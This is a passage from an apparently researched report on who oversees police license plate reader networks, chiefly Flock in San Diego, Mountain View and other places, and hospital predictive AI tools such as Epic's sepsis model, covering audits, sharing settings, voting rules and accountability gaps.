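In January 2024 the San Diego City Council went further and exempted databases and security cameras from the review process, over the objections of privacy advocates. Martinez (2024), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this a "stunning reversal" in *San Diego City Council Breaks TRUST*. The exemption has some justification, since a law that sends every records system to a public hearing will end up with a backlog like San Francisco's. But leaving out databases is awkward, because much police AI is software that searches or combines data police already hold.

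The police soon relied on a similar exemption. In December 2025 the department signed a contract for a free one-year pilot of Flock Nova, a platform that combines plate reader records, video, emergency dispatch calls and police files, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The vendor, Flock Safety, also supplied the city's plate readers. Nova would have cost $230,000 a year after the pilot. Lieutenant Kristopher McAndrew, who oversees surveillance reviews for the department, said that Nova was exempt because it only analyzed data from technology the council had already approved, and that the department never activated it.

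The Privacy Advisory Board first heard of the contract from Axios, which had obtained it through a public records request. "If something is exempt it never gets to us," said Tim Blood, the board's chair. The board doesn't decide what counts as surveillance technology. The police made that decision in this case, and nobody outside the department could dispute it until a reporter asked for the contract. McAndrew's reading of the law may well be right, but a wrong reading would also have gone unchallenged.

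### The December 2025 approval

San Diego's police began using plate readers on about 500 streetlights in 2024. In April 2025 the city's Privacy Advisory Board sent the council a memo asking for more rigorous audits. Eight days later the police department ordered the units that manage each technology to audit it every quarter. In June, McAndrew (2025), in *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements*, told the board that the department was also working with the California Department of Justice to revise its rules on sharing plate data. The board cannot give the police orders, but its memo changed how they audited themselves, presumably because they knew they would need the council's vote again.

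In November 2025 the board recommended that the police stop using the readers unless they adopted dozens of new rules on data collection, transparency and oversight. The police agreed to accept or consider most of them.

The council met the next month and heard from more than 100 speakers. It then let the police keep using 54 technologies, including the plate readers, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*. The vote on the readers was 5-3, according to *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026) from The Dispute Index, a website that compiles timelines of public disputes. Police Chief Scott Wahl told members that the department had expanded its audits and tightened its data-sharing rules. Members agreed to reconsider the system's funding, about $2 million a year, at the next annual review.

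A council with 54 technologies to review in one meeting can do little more than pick out the controversial ones and take the rest on trust. This council did pick out the right one, and it had its own advisory board's objections and a promise from the police to deal with them. But it didn't know that four months earlier, internal affairs investigators had used the readers on one of the department's own officers and on a woman who had called the police for help.

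### The searches on an officer and a domestic violence victim

The officer, Miguel Gonzalez, answered a domestic violence call in February 2025 and later began a sexual relationship with the alleged victim. According to La Prensa San Diego's *Campillo Withdraws Support for SDPD Flock Cameras* (2026), investigators alleged that he had gone to her home for sex while on duty. They had both plates searched in the Flock database to see whether his personal car and hers had been near each other, but the search returned nothing. The Dispute Index reports that location data from his patrol car later placed it at her home. Gonzalez admitted the relationship and has left the department.

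The department didn't think it had misused anything. It said internal affairs had used the readers in six investigations of specific allegations against employees, not for routine monitoring, and that its policy did not limit them to criminal cases.

The department has a fair case under its written rules. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (October 2025) limits use of the readers to "legitimate law enforcement purposes", which "include, but are not limited to" its examples. It allows any employee "conducting an official investigation" to review the data. It bans viewing video indiscriminately without "investigative or administrative need", which implies that an administrative need is enough. The chief may also allow anyone to see the data if that is in the department's best interest. This version came two months after the search, so investigators can't have relied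 on its exact words, but it was in place when the council voted in December.

In March 2025, the San Diego Police Department issued an order, *Flock Metadata Documentation*, telling officers to enter a case or event number "associated with a crime" for every plate search. An inquiry into an officer's relationship would not obviously have such a number, unless investigators used the one from the original domestic violence call. But in July the department issued a further order, covering all its technologies, that allowed officers to enter a case number, an event number or another unique identification code, which could include an internal affairs file number.

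So the council had approved a policy broad enough to cover searches that most of its members would probably have refused if asked. The argument for the searches is that an officer who begins a sexual relationship with a victim he met on duty is abusing his position, and a department that declined to investigate would deserve criticism. The argument against them is that nobody suspected the woman of anything, yet the police searched for her car's movements in a system that the public had accepted as a way to catch car thieves and murderers.

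### Who found out, and how

The department carried out the searches deliberately in August 2025, but the news took time to reach anyone who saw a problem. The public learned of them about 15 months later, on November 12, 2026, from Voice of San Diego's *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (2026), which drew on internal affairs records that the city had released.

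The police audits were unlikely to have revealed a problem. Under the use policy, a police supervisor checks that users have current training, that the system deletes old data on time, and that each search lists a complete case or incident number. These checks can catch someone who breaks a clear rule. In May 2025 the department stopped sharing plate data with out-of-state agencies, and when an officer shared it again, the department flagged the search immediately and gave the officer more training. But a search that the department considers legitimate will pass, even if the council or the public might object to it. Another division of the same police force does the second layer of checks, which the department calls an independent audit.

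The number of searches makes problems even harder for an outsider to notice. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* for 2025 lists more than 244,000 searches of plate data, or about 676 for each of the 361 cases they helped to advance. Even if each of the six internal affairs investigations had involved dozens of searches, those searches would have been a tiny fraction of the total. A council member could hardly find them without knowing what to look for, and the totals in a yearly report would not reveal them.

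The police officers' union also noticed the issue. It demanded in a letter that the city stop using the readers for administrative investigations that involved no crime, and it later told its members that the city had agreed, according to The Dispute Index. This was the most precise correction anyone proposed, and it came from a union representing the officers the department was searching for, while the woman had no union to represent her.

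### Why the council ended the program

Within days after Voice of San Diego's report, Councilmember Raul Campillo, a former prosecutor who had long supported the plate readers, withdrew his support, and Councilmember Marni von Wilpert called for a pause. Campillo and others initially asked for a suspension and an audit, according to *Renewed calls for city to remove license plate readers after police use* (Letoi, 2026). The council president moved the annual review up from December. On November 16, 2026, the council voted 7-0 to end the use of plate readers, and in a second vote it withdrew its authorization for the smart streetlights. Mayor Todd Gloria, who had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", promised to have the cameras off within 24 hours.

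The council could instead have amended the use policy to forbid administrative searches, as the union had asked. The annual review exists partly to allow such changes. The internal affairs searches were only one of several reasons the council chose the bluntest remedy.

Most of the opposition had other causes. Five of the nine members opposed the license plate readers before the news broke. Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the program several times, changed his mind in October because he was concerned that the cameras were frightening immigrants. Outside agencies, including federal immigration authorities, had run nearly 13,000 searches of the city's data before the police closed that access. The ACLU's local foundation sued in September. *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (Bowen, 2026) reports that a council committee voted to end the program on October 21.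 The full council still had to agree, and the mayor could veto the decision. Campillo's was the sixth vote, enough to override a veto. The revelation decided the outcome because the council was already close.

A narrower rule, such as a ban on administrative searches alone, would also have left the council dependent on the department. Police supervisors keep the log, train the users and run the regular audits, and the chief works for the mayor. The council would have had to rely on these same people to report any breach, even though it had learned from a news site about searches they considered proper. Campillo's statement was mostly about trust in "those responsible for managing this technology and its data", and Gloria conceded that "safeguards alone are not enough". If the council could have inspected the log itself or sent in an auditor it chose, it might have had a reason to try the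 narrower rule first.

Ending the program had a downside, though its size is uncertain. The police say that in 2025 the readers supported 269 arrests, helped to recover 259 stolen vehicles and four missing people, and aided in nearly a third of the city's 28 homicides. These figures count cases in which the readers played some part, so they don't show how many detectives would have solved without them. Some of the cases probably did depend on the readers, and the council gave up that help to stop a practice that involved six investigations, and to address outside searches and fears about immigration enforcement, which mattered more to several members.

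A representative of the mayor's office said that the vendor would remove the cameras at no cost to the city. Cancelling many other contracts would be more expensive, and a council that faces a large bill for cancelling has even less reason to act on a modest abuse.

### Nine votes out of fifteen in Los Angeles

San Diego's council could end the program because the law gave it that decision. In Los Angeles, the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian board over the police department, had the power to accept a new police tool. In September 2026 the commissioners voted 3-0 to approve a 10-year, $235 million contract with Axon, a police technology company. They also approved a separate three-month pilot in which Axon would put plate readers on streetlights at no cost to the city, according to MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026).

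The free license plate reader pilot alarmed the council more than the $235 million contract. On October 6 the council voted 10-4 to take jurisdiction over the commissioners' decision and sent the pilot to a committee. On October 27 the full council voted 9-6 to veto the pilot, one vote short of the ten it needed to send the agreement back to the commissioners (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). The pilot went ahead with the support of six of the 15 members.

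Supporters of the pilot had reasonable arguments. Councilmember Bob Blumenfield argued that the department had fixed the problem provisions in its policy, and that the council could review the policy in committee without delaying a project that staff had long been preparing. The police planned to introduce the new policy and the cameras together. The department's chief information officer said that the readers would not use facial recognition and that the pilot would test whether the technology suited the department and the neighborhoods asking for it. A supermajority rule also keeps a council from reopening every decision of a board it set up to supervise the police.

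The voting rule determines the outcome when a council is divided. San Diego's police need approval from a majority of the council before they can use a new surveillance tool, so a split council leaves them without it. In Los Angeles, once the commissioners had approved a tool, the police could use it unless two-thirds of the council voted to block it. Milwaukee's council also needs two-thirds of its members, ten out of 15, to change a police policy.

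San Diego's rules also somewhat favor keeping a tool once it is in place. Five of the nine council members can end a program if the mayor agrees, but it takes six, also two-thirds, if the mayor objects. Before Campillo changed sides, five members wanted the readers gone and the mayor wanted to keep them, so the readers would have stayed despite majority opposition. An authorization that expired every year unless the council renewed it would reverse this, because supporters would need the votes to keep the program.

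### The English version of the split

In England, national law separates paying for policing from directing it. The Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011 created elected police and crime commissioners for most police areas. The commissioner sets the force's budget and appoints the chief constable, but the chief constable directs and controls the officers. A commissioner who dislikes how detectives use some software can question the chief constable about it and refuse to fund it the next year, but can't order the detectives to stop using it in a particular kind of inquiry, because that would mean directing operations.

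Controlling the budget gives little control over AI that costs nothing extra. If a chatbot comes with office software the force already licenses, the commissioner may never get to approve or refuse it as a separate item. Free accounts bypass the finance offices of American cities in much the same way.

The Act also lets the commissioner call on a chief constable to resign or retire, after a set procedure. This penalizes the person who controls how the tool is used and keeps the tool in place. It works better than cancellation when a chief has ignored warnings or misled the public. It would be as clumsy as cancellation for something like San Diego's six internal affairs investigations, because a commissioner would have to threaten a chief's career over a practice that one added sentence in the use policy could have forbidden.

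## Who controls a police database that many agencies search?

San Diego's council had trouble supervising its own police force, and license plate readers usually involve many more forces. Once a city shares its plate data, officers in hundreds of other agencies can search it, and they answer to their own chiefs, sheriffs and councils.

### How a shared network works

Flock Safety, founded in 2017, runs the best-known network of this kind. The ACLU (2026) put the network at more than 120,000 plate readers nationwide in August. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, explains that the cameras photograph every passing car and send the pictures wirelessly to the company. Software turns each picture into text describing the plate, make, color, and details such as a roof rack or a broken window. It also compares the plate with a "hot list" of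 wanted vehicles and alerts police to a match.

Flock keeps the records in one central database. In August 2026 it cut its standard storage period from a month to a week, but an agency can still choose a different period if state law allows. Each customer's cameras form a "network", which the customer can keep private or share with named agencies, with every agency in the state ("statewide lookup"), or with agencies nationwide ("national lookup").

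To find a car, an officer in another city enters a plate or a description, a time range and a reason, and the software searches every network the officer can access at once. Flock gives each customer two monthly reports from its access log, one listing searches by the customer's own staff and the other listing outsiders' searches of the customer's cameras. Each entry gives the user, the agency, the time, the plate, the stated reason and the number of networks searched, but not the result.

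In California, Flock added a filter in July 2025 that blocks a search if the reason given for it contains certain words about immigration or reproductive health care. Since December 2025, officers there have also had to pick a type of offense from a list.

| Stage | What can change after the purchase | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | How many there are, and whether they are on | City officials and police; the vendor, if it owns the equipment |
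| Software | What it recognizes and which search features it offers | The vendor |
| Storage | How long records last | The police, within state law; the vendor sets the default |
| Sharing | Which outsiders can search | The police department's system administrator; the vendor, which has changed this setting for a whole state |
| Search | Who searches, and the reason they give | The officer searching, and that officer's own agency |
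| Access log | Which details it holds, and whether anyone reads it | The vendor chooses the details; the police choose whether to read them |
| Keyword filter | Which words it blocks | The vendor; in some places the police decide whether to use it |

A council that votes to buy cameras decides little beyond the first row, and sometimes not even that. Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), described a case in Eugene, Oregon, where Flock turned a camera back on after police had ordered it off. A resident told the department about it. The contract Flock offered Berkeley would also let the company, without the city's consent, make any upgrade it thought necessary to stay competitive.

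A council can write rules for every row, but those rules bind only its own employees and, through the contract, the vendor, not a deputy from another county who searches the database.

### Mountain View

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, had written such rules. Its council approved a one-year trial with Flock in May 2024. California law already barred police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, and the city's policy also required California agencies to get approval from the city's police before accessing the data. About 75 agencies had that approval.

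Mountain View's first Flock license plate camera went live on August 14, 2024. According to the city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), national lookup was active on that camera until November, and federal firearms agents in Kentucky and an Air Force base in Virginia were among those who searched its data. Statewide lookup was active on 29 of the city's eventual 30 cameras until police switched it off on January 5, 2026. The Mountain View Voice (2026) found that more than 250 agencies without approval ran about 600,000 searches of the city's data in the year to December 2025.

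That figure overstates how often anyone was looking for a car in Mountain View. A statewide search covers every network that shares statewide, so a search for a stolen truck at the other end of California would also appear in Mountain View's log. But the city's policy forbade all of these searches, and nobody knows how many of them returned a location.

The department had been auditing the system, though mostly its own officers' searches. It told the council that it had also checked outside searches at random intervals and found no violations. The Mountain View Voice noted that the department did not explain how those checks had missed hundreds of agencies. A deeper audit exposed the problem, and Police Chief Mike Canfield said the newspaper's request for the search records had partly prompted that audit. He said he could not say why the problem wasn't caught sooner.

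Approving agencies one at a time had not worked perfectly either. Mountain View had approved the El Cajon Police Department, which California's attorney general was suing for allegedly sharing license plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. El Cajon had searched Mountain View's data about 7,000 times in a year. Mountain View ended El Cajon's access on January 30, 2026, after a reporter asked about it.

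On February 2 Canfield turned off all 30 cameras. Mayor Emily Ann Ramos said Canfield could pause the system but could not cancel the contract without the council, according to KTVU's *Mountain View joins growing list of cities dumping Flock Safety cameras*. On February 24 the council voted unanimously to cancel it. One member suggested letting police keep searching Flock's database without contributing data, much like the borrowed searches in Milwaukee, but the Mountain View Voice reported that colleagues rejected the idea.

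The city had paid Flock $154,650. Police said the cameras had helped them investigate 194 burglaries and identify or arrest 41 suspects, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). As in San Diego, police might have solved some of those cases without the cameras.

### Who turned the sharing on?

In its first statement, the city of Mountain View said Flock had turned on national lookup without the police department's permission or knowledge. Flock replied that sharing settings "are always under the control of the agency", as Hassan reported in *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (2026).

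The police were more careful in their later report to the council. Changing either setting took one click on an administrator's screen, and Flock could not tell them who had clicked because the system kept no log of such changes when the first cameras were installed. Flock also could not explain how national lookup had switched off again.

Several facts support the city. The department said that Flock never mentioned either lookup tool during setup or training. Officials in nearby Los Altos made the same complaint, according to San José Spotlight's *Out-of-state police access Silicon Valley license plate readers*. The police chiefs of Santa Cruz and Capitola told Santa Cruz Local that they had shared data out of state without meaning to, and San Diego's police reported nearly three weeks of unintended access to their own system (San Diego Police Department, 2025). Flock Safety (2026) wrote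 in an email to California agencies that it had disabled national lookup for all of them in March 2025. The company could therefore change these settings without any action by the customer, which makes "always under the control of the agency" hard to accept as written.

Mountain View's police noticed statewide lookup was on and turned it off themselves, so they had the control that Flock described. Flock says every agency can see its sharing settings at any time, and the monthly report of outside searches would have listed agencies the city had never approved. A member of the civil rights group Secure Justice who reviewed the Los Altos records said it looked as if that city "wasn't paying attention".

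The city has not proved that Flock turned the settings on, and without a log it probably never will. Flock's reply also doesn't answer the more serious complaint. A police department can't use a control it doesn't know about, and Flock was in the best position to tell its customers. Flock conceded this more mildly in its email, saying that "clearer guidance and stronger safeguards" would have helped agencies comply.

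Canfield (2026), in *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield*, wrote that he had relied on Flock's assurances when he gave his own to residents, and that these "were not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice". The council had relied on the same assurances when it bought the cameras. Berkeley's board thinks the upgrade clause in Flock's contracts made the silent activation possible, and it advised its council to require written consent before Flock changes any feature that affects access. Nobody has established that Flock used that clause in Mountain View, but the advice would be sound even if it didn't.

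### Three routes to Washington State's data

In July 2025, researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights asked 48 police agencies in Washington State for their Flock reports and lists of sharing partners. They reviewed records from 35 jurisdictions and compared the agencies each had agreed to share data with to the agencies that had searched its data. State law restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement, so the researchers looked mainly for access by the US Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). They found three routes to the data.

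The researchers describe three ways that federal agencies get access. In the first, the front door, a local agency shares its network directly with a federal one. At least eight local agencies had done so with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The back door is access that the local agency never explicitly authorized, and the researchers found Border Patrol searches at ten police departments that had given no such permission. The side door is a local officer running a search for a federal agency as a favor. In May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches with the reason "ICE". The searches covered 89 networks and appeared in the logs of at least ten other agencies, none of which had been asked.

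The sharing lists were a poor guide to who could search the data. Police in Renton had listed no federal or out-of-state partners, but the Border Patrol searched their data. Renton's list showed 91 agencies sharing with its police, but its officers had run searches across as many as 6,511 networks.

The researchers could not determine how the Border Patrol got access. Local departments may have turned on national lookup without understanding what it did, or Flock may have given the Border Patrol access itself. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had partly confirmed the second explanation a few weeks before the study came out. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) wrote that the company had run limited pilots with two federal border and homeland security agencies and had not created separate permissions for federal users. Flock paused the pilots, put federal users in a separate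 category and removed them from both lookups. In response to the study, the company said it never shares data without a customer's knowledge or permission.

The study covers only agencies that handed over records, and the reasons given for some federal searches, such as "narcotics trafficking", may have had nothing to do with immigration. Five cities refused to release reports of outside searches, arguing that the reports were not public records because city staff had never reviewed them. A sixth said it had no reports to release because it had never run them. Whatever the legal merits of these arguments, nobody in the six cities had reviewed the outside searches.

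### A side door in San Francisco

The improper searches that San Francisco's police chief disclosed in June 2026 came through two intermediaries. The department shared its data with the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, one of about 80 "fusion centers" that pass information between local, state and federal agencies. The center gave nighttime access to the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group in Sacramento. According to Mission Local, the network's analysts ran searches for the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service, the Idaho and Oregon state police and others, for reasons ranging from homicide to poaching. The analysts reportedly did not know that California law forbade this.

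San Francisco's rules didn't cover the fusion center's analysts. The San Francisco Police Department's notice *26-011 ALPR Data Searches* forbids officers to run searches for federal or out-of-state agencies and states that the department's plate reader systems do not share data with such agencies. But the fusion center was a permitted partner, so its analysts' searches would have gone through even with the correct sharing settings.

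San Francisco police counted 299 improper searches over about a year, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. That was 0.005% of the total, which implies about six million searches. Each improper search also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies at the same time, so hundreds of departments had the same evidence in their logs. San Francisco said it was the first to notice.

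Flock's spokesperson said that the platform had worked properly and that its logs had let police find the problem: "This is how accountability is designed to work." That fairly describes the May 2026 audit, but not the earlier and much larger breach, in which out-of-state police ran 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data. The San Francisco Standard, a news outlet, uncovered that breach, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) noted when it urged the city to audit its system.

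### What an access log misses

Even a complete log does not record what the searches found. Chief Derrick Lew said police could not tell which of the 299 searches had produced a hit, so "we don't know what was actually disseminated" (KALW, *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*, 2026).

Columbus, Ohio, had even more searches to audit than San Diego, with 19.6 million searches of its data since November 2023, or nearly 20,000 a day. At ten seconds each, reviewing one day's searches would take more than 50 hours. Auditors therefore filter searches by the reason officers give, which works only if officers give their reasons honestly and in words the auditors thought to look for.

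Columbus found just over 15,000 immigration-related searches of its data, about one in every 1,300, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). ICE ran none of them. Federal agencies including the Border Patrol had searched the city's data more than 700 times, and police forces with formal agreements to help ICE had done so about 600 times. Most of the searches came from police forces elsewhere with no such agreement, and Columbus police ran only about 20. The department has since turned on keyword filters and stopped sharing nationally, and the mayor ordered an end to statewide sharing. Deputy Chief Tim Myers said about 300 of the searches would have remained if all these steps had been in place from the start. That estimate assumes officers blocked by the filter would have given up, but they could have typed a different reason.

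The ACLU reported that after Flock introduced a tool to block improper searches in 2025, officers discovered that it would accept "investigation" or "hehehe" as reasons for a search. A drop-down list prevents nonsense entries, but it also shows a dishonest user which answers will be accepted.

Two audits of the same log in Tiburon, a small California town, reached very different results. Police there disclosed improper searches by 23 agencies over six months. The Ark, a local newspaper, examined the same period and found 16,029 potentially illegal searches by 41 agencies, according to Local News Matters. The police's keywords would have missed nearly 97% of those searches. If Columbus's audit relied on similar keywords, its count of 15,000 is a minimum, and the true number may be much higher.

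Around the end of 2025, Flock also told customers that reports of outside searches would no longer include the officer's name, the plate or the free-text reason, according to emails quoted by the campaigner van Pelt in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*. Flock said the change was meant to protect officers and active investigations. Its concern was justified, because officers had been pasting whole case reports into the search box, and public records requests were making those reports public. But a city needs the removed details to judge whether an outsider's search was proper. Flock could have hidden them from the public and left them visible to the police who own the data. EFF argues that removing them puts California agencies in breach of state law.

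Search logs do help catch some officers who misuse plate databases. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases by August 2026 of officers searching these databases for unauthorized purposes, often to follow wives or former girlfriends. Flock cites such cases as evidence that its audit tool works. The ACLU responds that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%.

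### State laws and who enforces them

State law can bind agencies that a city council can't reach. In 2025 legislators in at least 16 states introduced bills on plate readers, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted any, according to News From The States' *Despite widespread interest, only 3 states passed license plate reader laws* (2025). More followed in 2026. Washington had no such law when the university's researchers published, but it now limits searches to purposes such as felonies, stolen vehicles and missing people, and requires police to delete most data after 21 days, according to Ban the Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). Connecticut's restrictions on police and other public agencies took effect on October 1, according to Chen's *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (2026). Missouri's governor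 ordered police to audit searches every month and to delete records within 30 days unless an active investigation needs them.

Enforcement is much weaker. Since 2023, Illinois has forbidden the sharing of license plate data for immigration or abortion enforcement. After a Texas officer searched plate readers in several states for a woman who had had an abortion, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias audited a sample of 12 local police agencies. The audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, access to Illinois data under a Flock pilot program. Giannoulias' office said Flock's leadership had not known about the pilot, according to the Wednesday Journal (2025).

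Giannoulias said that Flock had broken Illinois law, and Flock disputed that. It was unclear what would happen next because the law sets no specific penalties, as Adams reported in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (2025). Adams also found that just 14 Illinois departments were sharing data with 551 agencies outside the state. The law requires each of those agencies to promise in writing not to use the data for immigration or abortion cases. These promises are hard to check because the search log records only what the searcher chose to type.

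California has gone furthest in enforcement, but its attorney general did not sue El Cajon until October 2025, almost ten years after the state's ban on out-of-state sharing took effect. Much of the other pressure comes from private lawsuits, including a class action filed against Flock in February 2026. Individual officers face less risk than agencies. San José police fired an officer who had looked up a woman's movements and passed them to his cousin, whom she had accused of domestic violence. Prosecutors did not charge the officer, partly because California's law on unauthorized searches doesn't cover plate data.

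A bill that Wyoming legislators considered in the fall of 2026 would rely much less on finding and punishing bad searches. It would require police to delete a record within three minutes unless the plate matched an active investigation or a violation of law, leaving other agencies almost nothing to search. This would hinder cases where police learn which car they want only after the record has been deleted. Flock says that about 90% of searches happen within a week of the camera's recording the car, and a three-minute limit would defeat most of those. The state would also need a way to confirm that the vendor had deleted the records.

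## Who answers for an AI tool in a hospital?

A hospital's prediction tool can go wrong without anyone misusing it. When a plate reader is misused, by contrast, a person chose to run the search, and the log usually shows whose account it was. The hospital tool's accuracy depends on how closely current patients and records resemble the data its developer trained it on. They may resemble it less after the hospital switches to a new lab test, starts treating a different population or changes how staff record diagnoses. The tool still produces scores, and they look as reliable as before.

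Several groups handle a hospital's AI tool between the company that builds it and the nurse who reads its alerts. Many of them work for the same hospital, so they don't face the legal barriers that stop a city from correcting another county's deputies. Oversight can still fail because each group sees a different part of how the tool performs.

### From the maker to the bedside

The maker knows what data the model was trained on and how it performed in testing. The maker could also spot a fall in accuracy early by comparing many hospitals, but only if they report what happened to the patients the model scored.

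The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, reviews some tools before they go on sale. It had approved more than 1,200 AI devices by April 2026, nearly 80% of them for radiology, according to *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*. Software that interprets scans counts as a device, but much other hospital AI does not. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including administrative programs and some tools that advise a clinician who can independently review the reasons for the advice. The FDA also focuses its enforcement on automated AI with no physician involved, according to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026). This policy relies on the physician as a safeguard, although a physician who reads one score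 at a time has little means of knowing how often the scores are wrong.

Approval is also weak evidence that a tool will work in a particular hospital, because a model's accuracy varies with the patients it is used on. For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed people who work with AI in radiology. A scientist at a British hospital told them about a radiologist who had taken a tool's CE mark, a European certificate of conformity, as proof that it would work on the hospital's own scans. The FDA has begun to look at AI devices after they are sold, and in September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure their performance in daily use. The rules for newer products are even less settled. Hospitals were still advising the agency on frameworks for generative AI devices in October 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations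 to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

Many tools reach the hospital through its electronic health record, the software staff use to keep patients' charts. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had models from the company that made their record system. In a 2025 survey described in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems*, three-quarters of finance chiefs preferred vendors whose products work with their existing record system, and another 11% had no plans to invest in AI until it came through that system. Getting AI through the record system also suits nurses, because the models' scores appear on a screen they already have open.

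A hospital may never make a separate decision to buy an AI tool. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, reports that hospital staff found it hard to tell when a vendor had added AI to software they already owned, or had changed an AI tool enough to need a new review. City IT departments have the same problem. The health record vendor could watch for falling accuracy across all its customers, but a hospital can't count on this unless the contract requires it.

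The executive who signs for a tool sees its cost and perhaps its promised savings, but learns how accurate it is only if someone else measures and records that. Hospitals also differ in who makes the final decision. Parker and colleagues worked with six health systems that had set up AI oversight, and interviewed others. In some, the person whose budget paid for the tool decided. In others, a committee decided, or top executives did so on a committee's advice. The American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organization, advises hospitals to settle executive accountability before anything else (Justice, 2025, *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*). But its list of executives who might share the leadership has eight entries, from the chief nursing officer to the general counsel, and a hospital that appointed all of them would still have to decide which one answers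 for a tool.

In 2022 California's attorney general wrote to hospital chief executives, asking them to list the commercial decision tools they used and give a contact for whoever was responsible for checking each one for unequal effects on patients. Parker and colleagues say the letters made clear that hospitals needed a central inventory of these tools.

The IT team connects the tool to the lab results and vital signs it needs, then switches it on. The team may first run it in "shadow mode", in which the software scores real patients but hides the scores from the staff treating them, so that the hospital can compare the scores with what happened to those patients. After launch, IT staff will notice if the tool stops working or a data feed breaks, but they are unlikely to notice if the scores become less accurate, because they don't follow which patients fell ill.

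The department that uses the tool often sets the alert threshold, the score at which the software alerts staff. A low threshold catches more sick patients but produces more false alarms. The department is in the best position to notice a decline in the tool's performance, since it can get both the alerts and the eventual diagnoses, but somebody has to compare the two every few months. This comparison can mislead, because a patient who is treated in time after a correct alert may never develop the condition, and the alert will then look like a false alarm in the data.

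Clinicians notice false alarms easily because each one wastes their time. They are much less likely to notice misses, because a doctor who diagnoses a patient without an alert has no particular reason to think about the software. Complaints therefore tend to be about too many alerts, and the obvious response is to raise the alert threshold, which produces fewer alarms and more misses. A department could make a tool steadily less useful this way while its staff grew happier with it.

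### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of this problem is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic Systems, the leading US maker of electronic health records, supplied it to hundreds of hospitals without an FDA review.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured the chance that the model would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect model. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model got 0.63 in Michigan.

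At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 7% of the patients had sepsis, so for every 1,000 patients, the model raised about 180 alerts, caught about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases and missed the other 47. A nurse would have had to respond to roughly eight alerts to find one real case. The model flagged a patient whom doctors had failed to treat promptly in only 7% of sepsis cases, and those were the cases in which it could have helped most.

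These results came from one health system at one threshold, and a different threshold would have given a different mix of misses and false alarms. But the ranking score of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold, so no department could have made up for it by adjusting the threshold. The hospitals using the model had not publicly reported the problem. Researchers at a university hospital, who had the data and the time to investigate, discovered it.

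The finding no longer describes the product, because Epic revised the model in 2022. The company also recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, the health news site STAT reported that year. Local training should make the model more accurate, but each hospital may then be running a slightly different model. Other hospitals would therefore learn less from a check like Michigan's than they did in 2021, and each now has more reason to do its own.

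### What hospitals say about their own checks

The best national figures on hospitals' use of predictive AI come from a yearly technology survey that goes to the chief executive of every US hospital and is usually filled in by the chief information officer. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023. The survey's definition includes older statistical risk scores as well as machine learning. The most common use was still predicting which inpatients would get worse. Billing grew fastest, from 36% to 61% of the hospitals with predictive AI.

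In 2024, 82% of these hospitals said they had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% said they had done so for bias, almost the same as in 2023 (80% and 73%). In response to a new question, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after launch. Fewer hospitals had checked all or most of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for performance after launch. But the accuracy and bias shares on this stricter measure had risen from 63% and 44% in 2023.

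The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, yet 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. Only about 3% said that nobody had evaluated accuracy.

The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models, and respondents could name several groups:

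| Who is accountable | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Another committee, such as one for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

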